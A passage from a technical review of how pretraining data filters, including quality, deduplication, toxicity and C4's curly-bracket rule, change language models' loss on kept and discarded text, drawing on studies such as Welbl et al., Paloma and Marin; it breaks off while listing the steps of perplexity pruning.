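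The two models differ in more than the added web text. *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026) describes a modified version of EuroLLM's last training phase. The new version kept the original mixture of about 40 billion tokens and added 60 billion tokens of longer documents and code, 1.4 billion synthetic tokens for training on long contexts, and 5.8 billion tokens from Arquivo.pt. The archive text is only about 5% of the total. The new version also lengthened the context from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of AMALIA's advantage on the output probably comes from the archive text, since code is unlikely to help much with Portuguese news, but the comparison can't isolate that text's effect.

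The output sample is also not held out from AMALIA's training data. AMALIA's archive text was a preliminary version of the same corpus, and Vinagre and colleagues describe it as coming "from this exact collection". The final corpus has about seven times as many tokens, so AMALIA may have seen only some of the sampled documents. Even a partial overlap would lower its loss on the output sample but hardly on the rejected samples, which would exaggerate the difference between them.

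Vinagre and colleagues checked for memorization. They gave each model the first halves of 1,000 documents from the corpus and counted how many words of each continuation matched the original before the first difference. AMALIA and EuroLLM both matched 0.70 words on average. In 99% of cases, AMALIA matched no more than six words.

AMALIA therefore rarely reproduces its training documents, but this test would miss a smaller advantage. Raising the probability of every correct token by a quarter lowers the loss by 0.22 nats per token, but it may not change which token is most probable, in which case the continuations would stay the same.

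The most serious problem with the comparison is that AMALIA's developers added accepted text to a model's training data, whereas a filter removes rejected text. Training on filtered Portuguese news should teach a model the names of Portuguese politicians, footballers and television programmes, which also appear in the rejected pages from the same sites. AMALIA's loss on rejected text may well have fallen too, but by less than its loss on accepted text. The contrast would then be positive even though the added text had made nothing harder to predict.

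A proper test could start two models from the same EuroLLM checkpoint, train one on filtered archive text and the other on unfiltered archive text, and score both on held-out documents. One training run at AMALIA's scale took 80 hours on 256 Nvidia H100 processors. A smaller model trained mostly on archive text would need less compute and show a clearer effect, because noise can easily hide the effect of a 5% difference between two training mixtures.

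Vinagre and colleagues split their final corpus by EuroFilter score and found that AMALIA's top-1 accuracy was 0.63 on documents in the top 20% and 0.68 on the medium-quality documents below them. They suggest that AMALIA predicts medium-quality text better because it saw more of it in training. That is plausible, but EuroFilter scores educational value, and educational text may be denser and less formulaic than the blogs and news items that score lower. If EuroLLM showed the same difference, AMALIA's training on the corpus could not be the main cause.

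### What other open pipelines measure

A Thai project trained the kind of models that the Portuguese experiment lacks. In *Mangosteen*, Phatthiyaphaibun, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025) built a Thai corpus of 47 billion tokens. To test each step of their web filtering, they trained a new copy of GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of the text that remained after that step. They compared the models on two sets of benchmarks. The table gives the size of the Common Crawl data after each step and the average score on SEA-HELM, a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages.

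| Last step applied | Documents left, millions | Average SEA-HELM score |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw Thai crawl) | 202 | 7.04 |
| Language identification | 175 | 9.21 |
| Quality filters | 35.6 | 17.64 |
| Deduplication | 26.0 | 12.29 |
| Content filters | 25.1 | 17.80 |

The models trained on data from before and after the quality filters have the same architecture and number of training tokens. The only intended difference is the filtering, which keeps a fifth of the documents. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues compared the models only on benchmarks, although measuring the filter contrast would have taken very little extra computation for models of this size.

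The benchmark scores are hard to interpret. On one benchmark, the average fell by more than five points after deduplication, then recovered when the content filters removed just 3% of the remaining documents. With one model per step, much of that movement could be chance. On the other benchmark, the average rose only from 2.50 to 2.53 after the quality filters.

The same project did measure perplexity on one kind of rejected text. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues suspected that the usual minimum of 50 words was too low for Thai, so they scored 200,000 web documents with WangchanBART, an existing Thai model. Documents of 21 to 170 words had a median perplexity of 724, compared with 693 for longer documents. They took this as support for raising the minimum to 200 words.

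In terms of loss, though, the median perplexities of 724 and 693 differ by ln(724/693), or about 0.04 nats per token. The significance tests, which compared the whole sample with versions after different minimum lengths, gave p-values of 0.00. With more than 100,000 documents, such p-values are evidence of a difference but give little indication of its size. A perplexity of 700 also corresponds to a loss of 6.6 nats per token, so WangchanBART predicted nearly all of this text badly and was poorly suited to judging its quality. Many of the short documents in the printed examples look worthless, including login pages, menus and gambling advertisements, but the perplexity scores don't separate them well from the rest.

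Penedo and colleagues, who developed FineWeb, tested discarded text by training on it instead. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens of a 2013 snapshot that had survived deduplication across snapshots, and another on 171 billion tokens from the discarded portion, which they had deduplicated by itself. They found that deduplicating across snapshots had kept the worse part of the 2013 data. On inspection, the surviving text contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords than the discarded text.

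The experiment measures how useful discarded text is for training, not how well a filtered model predicts it. It also concerns deduplication, and its result would not carry over to a quality filter. A page that appears in many snapshots is often good, so removing pages that also appear in other snapshots can leave an old snapshot with mostly junk. Penedo and colleagues then deduplicated each snapshot separately and kept 20 trillion tokens.

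*FineWeb2* (2025), the multilingual successor to FineWeb from which Vinagre and colleagues took their Portuguese thresholds, deduplicates text before filtering it. Its developers chose this order so that they could directly see each filter's effect on the final dataset. Measuring loss on rejected text requires the same order. For each of several test languages, the developers trained models on 350 billion tokens from before and after deduplication, and found that deduplication brought little or no improvement in some languages.

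Most other comparisons of filters, including those in DataComp-LM and GneissWeb, rely on benchmark scores. In GneissWeb, for example, removing repeated passages from FineWeb raised the average score of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 55.99 to 57.39.

*Dolma* (2024), a corpus from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), compares quality filters by perplexity as well as by benchmarks. The perplexity tests use parts of Paloma, a collection of texts from many sources, including Wikipedia, scientific papers, the forums 4chan and Gab, and tweets in African American English. Web filters tend to discard some of these kinds of text, so the results are more informative about rejected text than benchmark scores are. But the test documents were chosen by source, not by whether the filters rejected them, so a well-written 4chan post might pass a quality filter and a Wikipedia page that is mostly a list might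 fail it. To measure loss on rejected text, an experimenter would have to run each filter on the test documents and report the loss separately for those that pass and those that fail.

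## Toxicity filters and the loss on toxic and minority-dialect text

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models on C4 with and without a toxicity filter and measured their loss on held-out documents grouped by toxicity. The filter raised the loss on the most toxic documents by 0.5 to 0.9 nats per token, and hardly changed it on the least toxic ones except at the strictest setting. It also raised the loss more on text by and about minority groups than on comparable text, probably because the classifier behind the filter often mistakes such text for toxic.

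### Training with and without the filter

The filter uses Perspective API, a classifier that the Google unit Jigsaw trained on online comments. Jigsaw defines toxic text as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective's score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that a text is toxic, so a higher score means the text is more likely to be toxic, not necessarily that it is more abusive.

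Welbl and colleagues trained one model of 1.4 billion parameters on C4, and three more of the same size on C4 without the documents whose toxicity scores were above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 respectively. All four trained for the same number of steps. These thresholds are very strict, since 0.7 to 0.9 would be advisable for moderating content. Only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more, but the strictest filter discards 78% of the corpus.

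The table gives losses on C4's validation documents, including the losses of a smaller unfiltered model. The last two columns are calculated by subtraction, and the contrast uses the large unfiltered model as its baseline.

| Model | Documents kept | Loss, scores below 0.1 | Loss, scores of 0.5 or more | Raw gap | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, 1.4 billion | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 0.32 | – |
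| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 1.05 | 0.73 |
| Unfiltered, 417 million | 100% | 2.55 | 2.91 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The 0.1 threshold gives the cleanest comparison, because the filter then accepts exactly the documents that score below 0.1. Filtering raised the loss by 0.02 on those documents and by 0.66 on the most toxic ones. The filtered model's loss is 0.96 higher on the most toxic documents than on the accepted ones, but a third of that gap exists without filtering.

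The smaller model is a useful control because, on C4 as a whole, it and the model with the strictest filter are worse than the large unfiltered model by about the same amount. The smaller model's loss is higher than the large unfiltered model's by nearly the same amount on both groups of documents (0.25 and 0.29), while the filtered model's is higher by 0.17 on one and 0.90 on the other. A general loss of ability therefore can't explain the filtered model's uneven increase in loss.

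The filtered model's lower expectation of toxic text also can't explain its higher loss on that text. Welbl and colleagues generated short texts from each model without a prompt, in batches of 25, and counted a text as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.5. At least one text was toxic in 16% of batches from the unfiltered model and 4% of batches from the model with the strictest filter. If the texts in a batch are independent, about 0.7% of the unfiltered model's texts and 0.16% of the filtered model's are toxic. The lower expectation therefore adds about ln(0.7/0.16), or 1.5 nats, to the loss on a whole toxic document.

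In a second test with longer texts, the filtered model's figure rounded to zero, so the true expectation part may be larger. But even if the filtered model produced toxic text only once in a hundred million documents, the expectation part would be about 13 nats. Over the roughly 430 tokens of an average C4 document, that is 0.03 nats per token out of a rise of 0.90, so nearly all of the rise must come from the coverage part.

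The 0.1 threshold rejects 43% of C4, but only about one in seventy of the rejected documents scores 0.5 or more, so the average rise in loss on rejected text is probably much smaller than on the most toxic documents. For the strictest filter, the loss on C4 as a whole implies an average rise of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 nats on documents scoring 0.1 or more. That filter also rejects about three fifths of the documents scoring below 0.1, so the rise of 0.17 on that group doesn't measure the filter's effect on accepted text.

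The "unfiltered" models were also trained on filtered web text, since C4's blocklist had already removed documents containing obscenities and slurs. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) used a version of C4 without the blocklist. Removing documents that scored above 0.5 cut that dataset by 24%, and the blocklist alone would have cut it by 21%. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, but the gap between 24% and 0.6% suggests that the blocklist catches most of the text that Perspective scores as toxic. A model trained without the blocklist would probably predict toxic text better, which would make the contrast larger.

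### Text by and about minority groups

Welbl and colleagues also measured their models' loss on two collections of text from outside C4. The first contains Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors and about Americans of four ethnic backgrounds. The second contains tweets that a statistical model classifies, with a probability above 0.8, as either African-American English or "White-Aligned English", the variety it associates with white Americans.

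The unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on the African-American English tweets and 4.77 on the white-aligned ones. Welbl and colleagues allowed for such differences by comparing how much filtering raised the loss on each group of tweets.

Filtering raised the loss on every group, but by different amounts. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about actresses and male actors about equally well (3.414 and 3.412), but the filtered models did worse on those about actresses. Filtering also raised the loss more on African-American English than on white-aligned English. Among the ethnic groups, the loss rose most on sentences about Hispanic Americans. The unfiltered model's loss was lowest on those sentences (3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans), so someone looking only at the filtered model's loss could have missed the increase.

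### Detoxifying a model after its first training

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern with methods that start from a finished model. They applied four of them to GPT-2 medium:

- Domain-adaptive pretraining continues the model's training on nontoxic comments. It is the only one of the four that changes the main model's training data.
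- PPLM adjusts the model's internal state as it generates text, using a toxicity classifier to choose the direction.
- GeDi combines the model's probabilities for each token with those of a smaller model trained on nontoxic text.
- Output filtering generates ten texts and returns the one that a classifier considers least toxic.

The first three methods raised perplexity substantially on toxic tweets and less on nontoxic tweets in white-aligned English. The increase was disproportionately large on nontoxic tweets that were in African-American English or mentioned minority identities. PPLM, for example, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets with identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim", which is equivalent to raising the loss by 0.74 and 1.46 nats per token.

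Stronger detoxification widened the difference in perplexity between dialects. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English, and the strongest setting of GeDi that Xu and colleagues charted increased the ratio to almost 400. The difference in loss thus grew from 1.1 to 6.0 nats per token. GeDi can have such a large effect because it changes the probability of every token, so the penalty accumulates throughout the text.

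Output filtering accepts or rejects a whole text, so its penalty applies only once per text. Xu and colleagues assign it the same perplexity as the original model because it acts after generation, but filtering does change the probability of each text that reaches the user. Welbl and colleagues calculated that picking the least toxic of four samples raises the loss on their Wikipedia sentences by at most 0.09 to 0.13 nats per token, depending on the group.

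Domain-adaptive pretraining is the closest of these methods to a data filter, but Xu and colleagues compared it only with the original GPT-2. Continued training on online comments could make any model worse at predicting tweets, even with the toxic comments left in. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this domain shift probably explains part of the rise in loss on nontoxic tweets. Comparing their model with one trained on the same comments, including the toxic ones, would show how large that part is.

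### How the classifier's errors reach the language model

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments used to train toxicity classifiers. Annotators who don't know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic. People also direct a lot of abuse at minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" appear more often in toxic comments than in others. A classifier trained on these comments therefore treats both the dialect and such words as signs of toxicity. A filter based on the classifier removes harmless text along with the abuse, so a language model trained on what remains learns less about how such harmless text usually continues.

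Welbl and colleagues found signs of both errors in Perspective. It scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the white-aligned ones. Some of this difference could reflect real differences in the tweets. But human raters found the unfiltered model's continuations of the two sets of tweets about equally toxic (0.11 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1), while Perspective found toxic continuations considerably more often after the African-American English tweets.

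The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the texts that the unfiltered model generated from a standard set of prompts, but in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5 for toxicity. For the model with the strictest filter, the word appeared in 30.2% of the texts scored above 0.5. One of the researchers read 50 such texts and judged 32% to be false positives and 34% unclear. Perspective also mistakenly gave a score of 0.95 to a generated advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons.

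Strict thresholds make these errors more harmful. If Perspective gives a harmless blog post a score of 0.25 because its author mentions being gay, a moderator using a threshold of 0.7 will keep it, but all three training filters will remove it. Welbl and colleagues add that Jigsaw focuses its efforts to reduce bias on higher scores.

### Inferring what a filter removes from the losses

A filter's effect on different kinds of text gives evidence of what it removes, which may differ from what its developers named it after. A filter that removed only abuse should affect Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors equally. Welbl and colleagues found a difference, which suggests that their filter also unintentionally selected by gender.

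Their other results suggest that the filter may also have selected by genre. On LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of passages from novels, the model with the strictest filter got only 34.9% right, while the smaller unfiltered model, with about the same overall loss on C4, got 41.9%. Using the same classifier, Longpre and colleagues found that books had more profane, toxic and sexual content than any other part of the Pile. The strictest filter may therefore have removed a lot of storytelling, though neither experiment tested this directly.

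Running a filter on labelled text shows what it removes without training a model. *Data Caricatures* (2025) did this with 16 language, toxicity and quality filters, using web pages and social media posts in African-American and white-aligned English. But a model's losses measure how much filtering worsens its predictions, and a filter's acceptance rates don't, because the model may learn from other documents part of what it would have learned from the removed ones.

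A filter can be unfair even if it barely changes the loss. Welbl and colleagues give the example of a filter on a model's output that treats every text about actresses as toxic and lets each one through only with probability ε. The loss on such a text rises by at most −ln(ε) nats in total, which is 0.018 nats per token if ε is one in a hundred million and the text has 1,000 tokens. The loss would hardly change, even though the system would almost never write about actresses. They argue that a training filter could have the same effect on a model that learned the filtered distribution perfectly. Loss is therefore good for detecting missing coverage, but it is a poor way to detect a change in how often a model raises a subject.

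The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of dialect from that of toxicity. The white-aligned tweets control for the format, but Welbl and colleagues didn't distinguish harmless tweets from abusive ones within each dialect. The larger rise in loss on African-American English could come partly from the filter removing profanity as intended and partly from it removing harmless text by mistake.

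Xu and colleagues came closer to separating dialect from toxicity by using pairs of tweets that express the same thing in each dialect and keeping those that Perspective rated nontoxic. Relying on Perspective probably excluded some of the harmless tweets that classifiers misjudge most badly, so the true bias may be larger than they measured. In a better test, speakers of each dialect would judge the tweets, and researchers would then compare across dialects how much a training filter raises the loss on tweets the speakers consider harmless.

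### Later experiments with toxic training data

Longpre and colleagues tested whether a model needs toxic training data to recognize toxicity. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 and the Pile filtered at different toxicity thresholds, then fine-tuned each on labelled examples. On the hardest of their four tests, the model trained on all of C4 scored 84.2, and the model trained only on documents with toxicity ratings up to 0.3 scored 75.6. The filtered model scored 0.9 to 6.9 points lower on the other three tests. It also wrote toxic text much less often.

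Longpre and colleagues also tried the opposite filter, removing the least toxic 8% of C4. The model trained on the rest had the best score on all four tests, but generated more toxic text. These results fit with a large coverage part, because a model trained on too little toxic text should have trouble both predicting and classifying it. Fine-tuning on labelled examples didn't fully make up for the missing text. The test scores are less direct evidence than a loss, and the team could afford only one training run for each version.

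Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text instead of removing it. They trained models of about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, which made up 0% to 25% of the total, with two models for each mixture. The loss on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages, was 2.60 without the 4chan posts and 2.62 when they made up 10% of the data.

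The model trained with 4chan data generated more toxic text at first, but its toxicity was easier to suppress. Li and colleagues used steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activations away from it during generation. On one set of prompts, weak steering reduced the 4chan model's toxicity score from 49.5 to 16.3, with a loss of 2.65. Strong steering reduced the C4-only model's score from 41.4 to only 19.8 and raised its loss to 2.88.

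The experiment doesn't give a filter contrast, because Li and colleagues measured the loss only on ordinary web text. They also added 4chan posts instead of restoring the documents that C4's filters had rejected. If the 4chan model predicted toxic web pages better, some of the improvement could come from training on forum posts in general, not on toxic text in particular.

Adding toxic text did not clearly separate toxicity from identity terms either. Li and colleagues listed the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction in each model. The list for the model trained only on C4 includes "Gay" and "rapper", and the list for the model trained with 25% 4chan data includes "Jew" and "Jews" alongside "stupid" and "worst". They used labelled comments to find the directions, so the identity terms could reflect bias in the labels, hostile use of the words in the training data, or both.

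*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) describes a compromise that keeps toxic text in the training data without training the model to produce it. One version leaves toxic tokens out of the loss, and another penalizes the model for giving them a high probability. In both, the model still uses those tokens as context for predicting the rest of the document. Such a model could have a high average loss on toxic documents even if it understood them well. An experimenter would have to score the toxic tokens separately from the ordinary words that follow them, because only the loss on the ordinary words would indicate how well the model had learned to use toxic text as context.

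## Six training corpora compared on 546 kinds of text

The toxicity experiments varied one filter on one corpus, while Magnusson and colleagues compared six complete corpora. In 2023, they trained a model on each and measured how well it predicted 546 kinds of text, which they published as the Paloma benchmark. The three models trained only on filtered Common Crawl pages had extreme losses on a few kinds of text. The one trained on C4 predicted scientific papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, worse than random guessing would. This is probably because C4's developers had removed every page containing a curly bracket, which LaTeX uses constantly.

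### The models, the test texts and the controls

All six models have 1 billion parameters and trained on about 150 billion tokens. Three of the corpora consist entirely of filtered Common Crawl pages:

- C4, which comes from a single snapshot.
- mC4-en, the English part of a larger corpus, which Magnusson and colleagues describe as applying C4's methods to 71 snapshots.
- RefinedWeb, the web corpus behind the Falcon models, which has stricter deduplication and blocks adult content by web address instead of by word.

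The other three corpora are The Pile, RedPajama and Dolma, which add sources such as books, scientific papers and computer code. RedPajama imitates the training data of Meta's first Llama model, and C4 is one of its seven parts. The models are small by current standards and most of the corpora are dated, but the comparison is unusually well controlled.

The test texts come from 16 sources, which Magnusson and colleagues divided into domains using the sources' existing labels. The domains include 100 Reddit forums, 100 programming languages, 99 websites and 167 academic fields. Most domains have about 100,000 tokens for validation and another 100,000 for testing.

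The study follows five guidelines, each of which prevents a particular error.

| Guideline | What Magnusson and colleagues did | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Decontamination | Deleted training documents that shared a paragraph with the test texts | Memorized passages make the loss too low |
| Training order | Used the same shuffling procedure for every model | Text seen late in training has more influence, so a lucky order could look like a better corpus |
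| Subsampling | Took samples of about equal size from every domain | Small domains get noisy scores |
| Vocabulary | Gave every model the same tokenizer | Perplexities per token aren't comparable between tokenizers |
| Evaluation format | Scored each document separately and cut long ones in the same way | The loss depends on what else is in the context and where the cuts fall |

Ignoring the last guideline can cause an error as large as a filter's effect. Magnusson and colleagues scored an existing model on several samples of C4, each with 4 million tokens. When they scored documents separately, the perplexity was 22.0, with a variation of 0.16 between samples. When they joined documents to fill the model's context, it was 21.6, with a variation of 3.5. The larger variation is about 0.16 nats per token, enough to hide many of the differences an experimenter would want to measure.

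The controls have two gaps. Magnusson and colleagues did not decontaminate the code, because lines of code are short and often repeated. The models trained on code may have seen some of the test programs, which would exaggerate their advantage over the models trained only on web pages. The team also trained only one model per corpus, because repeating the runs would have cost too much.

### Worse than guessing at random

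The three models trained only on Common Crawl had higher perplexity than the other three on most of the test data, partly because Magnusson and colleagues chose mostly domains from outside Common Crawl. More surprisingly, these models performed unevenly. The C4 model's perplexity was 391,171 on the arXiv papers in RedPajama but 14 on the academic papers in Dolma, even though the two collections overlap.

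In terms of loss, these figures are

ln(391,171) = 12.9 nats per token

ln(14) = 2.6 nats per token

The C4 model's loss on the arXiv papers is 2.1 nats higher than the 10.8 nats it would get by guessing uniformly over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. This means that the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct tokens was about an eighth of what uniform guessing would give.

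Training on C4 made this model worse at predicting LaTeX than it was at the beginning. A language model's predictions are close to uniform before training, so a model that learned nothing about LaTeX should have a loss of about 10.8. Lack of practice therefore doesn't fully explain the result. The expectation part can't explain it either, because it adds only a few nats to a whole paper.

Averaging perplexities makes the failure look even larger. Magnusson and colleagues averaged perplexity over the domains within each source, and RedPajama has seven domains. If the C4 model had a loss of 3.0 nats on the other six, its average perplexity would be about 56,000. Averaging the losses instead gives 4.4 nats, or a perplexity of 82. An experimenter who wants one number for many kinds of text should average the losses but still look at each domain separately.

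### C4's curly-bracket rule

C4's developers wanted natural language, so they tried to keep out computer code by discarding any page that contained a curly bracket, a character that is common in programming languages and rare in ordinary prose. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced C4, describes this filter.

LaTeX puts section titles, citations, fractions and much else inside curly brackets. RedPajama's arXiv papers are in LaTeX, while Dolma's academic papers are mostly plain text. The rule therefore fits the difference between 391,171 and 14 well. C4 contains plenty of academic prose, since the scientific publisher Springer and the US medical archive NCBI are among the 20 websites with the most pages in it, but it should contain none of the curly brackets that fill a LaTeX document.

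The training procedure may explain why a missing character could be so harmful. Each training step raises the probability of the token that came next and lowers the probabilities of the others, so training only lowers the probability of a token that never comes next. Normally these decreases shrink as the probability approaches zero, because the gradient, which tells the optimizer how to adjust the model, becomes tiny. However, Magnusson and colleagues used a version of Lion, an optimizer whose step size doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. It may have kept lowering the probability of unseen tokens long after another optimizer would have nearly stopped.

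If a quarter of the tokens in a LaTeX paper contained a curly bracket and the model had a loss of 4 nats on the rest, an average of 12.9 nats would require a loss of about 40 nats on each token with a bracket. The model's predictions for the tokens after a bracket would probably be worse too, because it had never learned to use a bracket as context.

This explanation also fits another result. Between 20 billion and 150 billion training tokens, the model trained on C4 got worse on 65 domains and the model trained on mC4-en got worse on 43, while the other four models got worse on only six in total. If the models merely lacked relevant text, we would expect their losses on it to level off rather than rise. Magnusson and colleagues similarly suggest that the mC4-en model may have got worse on one domain because the corpus's content filters removed words that people often use when discussing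 dating and sexuality.

Other explanations for the arXiv result are weaker. The C4 model did well on Dolma's papers, which rules out unfamiliarity with the subject matter or a general failure in training. Magnusson and colleagues suspect a training problem in a different model, the one trained on RedPajama, because its perplexity often jumped at the final checkpoint, shortly after a spike in its training loss. Small formatting differences, such as an extra space at the end of each document, are far too rare in a long paper to raise the average loss by 10 nats. Untrained tokens, sometimes treated as a separate explanation, are probably how the rule raised the loss here.

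Magnusson and colleagues suggest that applying a single set of filters to a single source may have completely removed some types of language, but they don't mention the curly-bracket rule. Their evaluation code could be used to test directly whether the rule is responsible, because it records the average loss for each string in the vocabulary. If it is, the C4 model should have a very high loss on tokens with curly brackets and a much lower loss on ordinary words in the same papers. In an analysis of another model on web text, they found that the most common 5% of strings accounted for about half of the total loss. Rare strings therefore have little effect on the total for most test sets, and a model could predict some of them very badly without anyone noticing.

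### The same failure with other filters

The rule can't explain every spike. On programs written in Max, a language for music and multimedia, the RefinedWeb model had a perplexity of 21,652 (a loss of 10.0 nats per token) and the mC4-en model had a perplexity of 1,409 (7.3 nats per token). Both losses are very high, but neither is worse than random guessing.

Max programs are usually stored as long nested lists in curly brackets. The brackets do not seem to be the only problem, because the C4 model should then have done worst on these programs, and Magnusson and colleagues single out the other two models instead. RefinedWeb was filtered differently from C4, so its model may have been trained on text with curly brackets but on very little with Max's deep indentation and long runs of numbers. Software for extracting web text tends to strip out such text, and quality rules tend to reject it.

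The size of the Max figures is also uncertain, because a sample of 100,000 tokens may contain only a few dozen documents if they are long, as Magnusson and colleagues warn about books. A few unusual programs could then determine the result.

### Median perplexity as a measure of difficulty

To find out which failures were specific to a corpus, Magnusson and colleagues estimated how hard each domain is for any model. They took the median perplexity of the six models on each domain and plotted the domains in order of their medians. The median works better than the mean because one failure hardly affects it. If five models had perplexities between 12 and 16 on a domain and the sixth had 391,171, the median would stay in that range, but the mean would be about 65,000.

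A model that learned equally well from all kinds of text should have scores that follow the order of the medians, perhaps with a constant difference. The models trained on mixed sources generally did. The models trained only on Common Crawl departed from the order more often, always by scoring worse than the median. The Pile model also departed from it, but its scores on some academic fields and programming languages were far lower, and so better, than the median, probably because its training data included similar text.

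Results from other models support the idea that some domains are harder for all language models. *xLSTM* (2024), which introduces a new model architecture, lists Paloma scores for five models with four types of architecture, each with about 1.4 billion parameters and all trained on the same data. In a sample of those scores covering 4chan and eight websites, all five models had their lowest perplexity on NCBI's medical pages (7.1 to 8.0) and their highest on the games site IGN (15.4 to 17.1).

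The median is still only a rough measure of difficulty. Three of the six models trained only on filtered Common Crawl, so if all three corpora lacked some kind of text, the median loss on that text would rise. If all six developers had removed the same kind of text, every model would predict it badly and it would look inherently difficult. A model trained on unfiltered text is a better baseline for measuring a filter.

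### Document length on the fringe forums

Paloma includes three sources that researchers have studied for hate speech: 4chan, the social network Gab, and a group of anti-feminist forums known as the manosphere. Magnusson and colleagues warn against treating a model's loss on these sources as a measure of its familiarity with toxic text, because perplexity on them closely follows the average length of their documents.

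Gab's documents are single short posts, so the model has little context and perplexity is high. The 4chan and manosphere documents are whole threads joined together, and perplexity is lower. Each 4chan thread also starts with a standard header, which is easy to predict. In *xLSTM*, the model with the Llama architecture had a perplexity of 9.4 to 10.0 on samples from 4chan and 12.4 on the *Daily Mail*. This difference doesn't show that 4chan is better written or that the model had seen more of it.

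Comparing two models on the same documents removes most of this problem, although short documents still give more weight to the expectation part.

### Why the study doesn't measure a filter

The six corpora differ in their sources, dates, extraction software, deduplication and filters, and any of these could be the reason when the C4 model does worse than the Dolma model on a domain. RedPajama contains C4 and adds the LaTeX papers on which the C4 model failed. Comparing the two therefore measures what a model gains from training on LaTeX, and provides little evidence about the web pages that C4's filters removed.

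The test domains aren't sets of accepted and rejected text either. Most of the pages that C4's bracket rule rejects are probably ordinary web pages with a bit of leftover JavaScript, and very few are likely to be LaTeX papers. To measure the rule's effect, an experimenter would build C4 from the same snapshot with and without the rule, train a model on each version, and score both models on held-out pages that only this rule rejects.

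If the filtered model had a loss of 40 nats on each token with a curly bracket, 15 such tokens would raise the average loss on a 1,000-token page by about 0.6 nats. That is as large as the effect of a strict toxicity filter on toxic text, and it would happen even if the model predicted the rest of the page well. Experimenters should therefore also report the loss excluding tokens that never appear in the filtered corpus.

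### A rise in C4 loss during the Marin project

Marin, a Stanford-based project that trains language models in public, reported a "large increase" in the loss on Paloma's C4 text after switching to more strictly filtered data. Its 8-billion-parameter model trained mostly on DCLM Baseline, the filtered corpus from DataComp-LM, for the first 3.8 trillion tokens. For the next trillion, the developers replaced this with a more strictly selected part of the same corpus and took about 30% of the data from papers, mathematics, encyclopedias and similar sources. They also cut the learning rate to a tenth of its former value, which would normally have lowered the loss.

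The developers suspect that the documents in the new data are formatted differently from those in C4, but did not investigate. Later, they trained the model on Nemotron-CC, another filtered version of Common Crawl, and the loss on C4 fell considerably below its earlier level. It fell again when they reduced the learning rate a second time, although 30% of the data once more came from sources they considered high-quality. Those sources are therefore unlikely to have caused the first rise, and the web text is a more likely cause.

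Stricter selection could explain the results as well as formatting does. Nemotron-CC comes in several quality levels, and the low and medium-low levels made up 19% of the data in that last phase. The model may have predicted C4 better because it was again training on ordinary and mediocre web pages. The developers could have separated the two explanations by reformatting the strictly selected text to match C4 and training on it again. They also changed the batch size and other settings between the two phases. In *#934 Phoenix Cooldown Mix Ablation*, a plan for further tests, they acknowledge that their earlier tests had not carefully controlled for changing the data during training.

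Earlier in the same run, a small formatting difference made the losses misleading. The developers had been lowering the learning rate briefly at regular intervals, and then doubled the length of each reduction. The loss fell on C4 and Wikipedia, but rose on the Reddit forums, 4chan, the manosphere and a collection of tweets that includes African-American English. The training data had not changed, though the rises could be mistaken for the effect of a toxicity filter. They occurred because the test texts in some domains ended with a space, whereas the training documents did not, and the longer reductions had led the model to give a final space an even lower probability. In a tweet of 25 tokens, an extra 10 nats on a final space would raise the average loss by 0.4 nats per token.

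Missing markup can hurt a model's predictions even when the model has learned the contents of a text very well. Marin's first version of a 32-billion-parameter model accidentally trained on test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The leaked copies lacked the marks that the original puts around calculations. When the prompt used the original format, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison, even though it had trained on the questions. The developers found that it had become much worse at predicting the missing marks. The C4 model's failure on LaTeX is similar, since that model had also learned the subject from text without the markup. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* also compares ways to extract text from web pages and concludes that keeping some of the formatting lowers the loss on Paloma.

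*DataDecide* (2025) is a better starting point for measuring a single filter, because its developers trained separate models from scratch on 25 corpora, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They saved more than 30,000 checkpoints. Some of the corpora are versions of the same dataset with different filtering or deduplication. The developers judged the corpora by accuracy on 10 benchmark tasks, but the checkpoints could also be used to compare losses on documents that one version keeps and another discards. The main work would be checking that neither the test documents nor near-copies of them were in the training data.

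## Pruning by perplexity and the loss on the unpruned corpus

In perplexity pruning, developers score every document with one language model, keep those whose perplexity falls in a chosen range, and train another model on them. In experiments from 2024, this improved benchmark scores but raised the loss on text from the original corpus by 0.06 to 0.08 nats per token. That text includes both accepted and rejected documents, so the loss on the rejected documents probably rose by more than 0.1 nats per token.

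### How perplexity pruning works

Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Split the corpus at random into two parts.
2. Train a small reference model on the first part.
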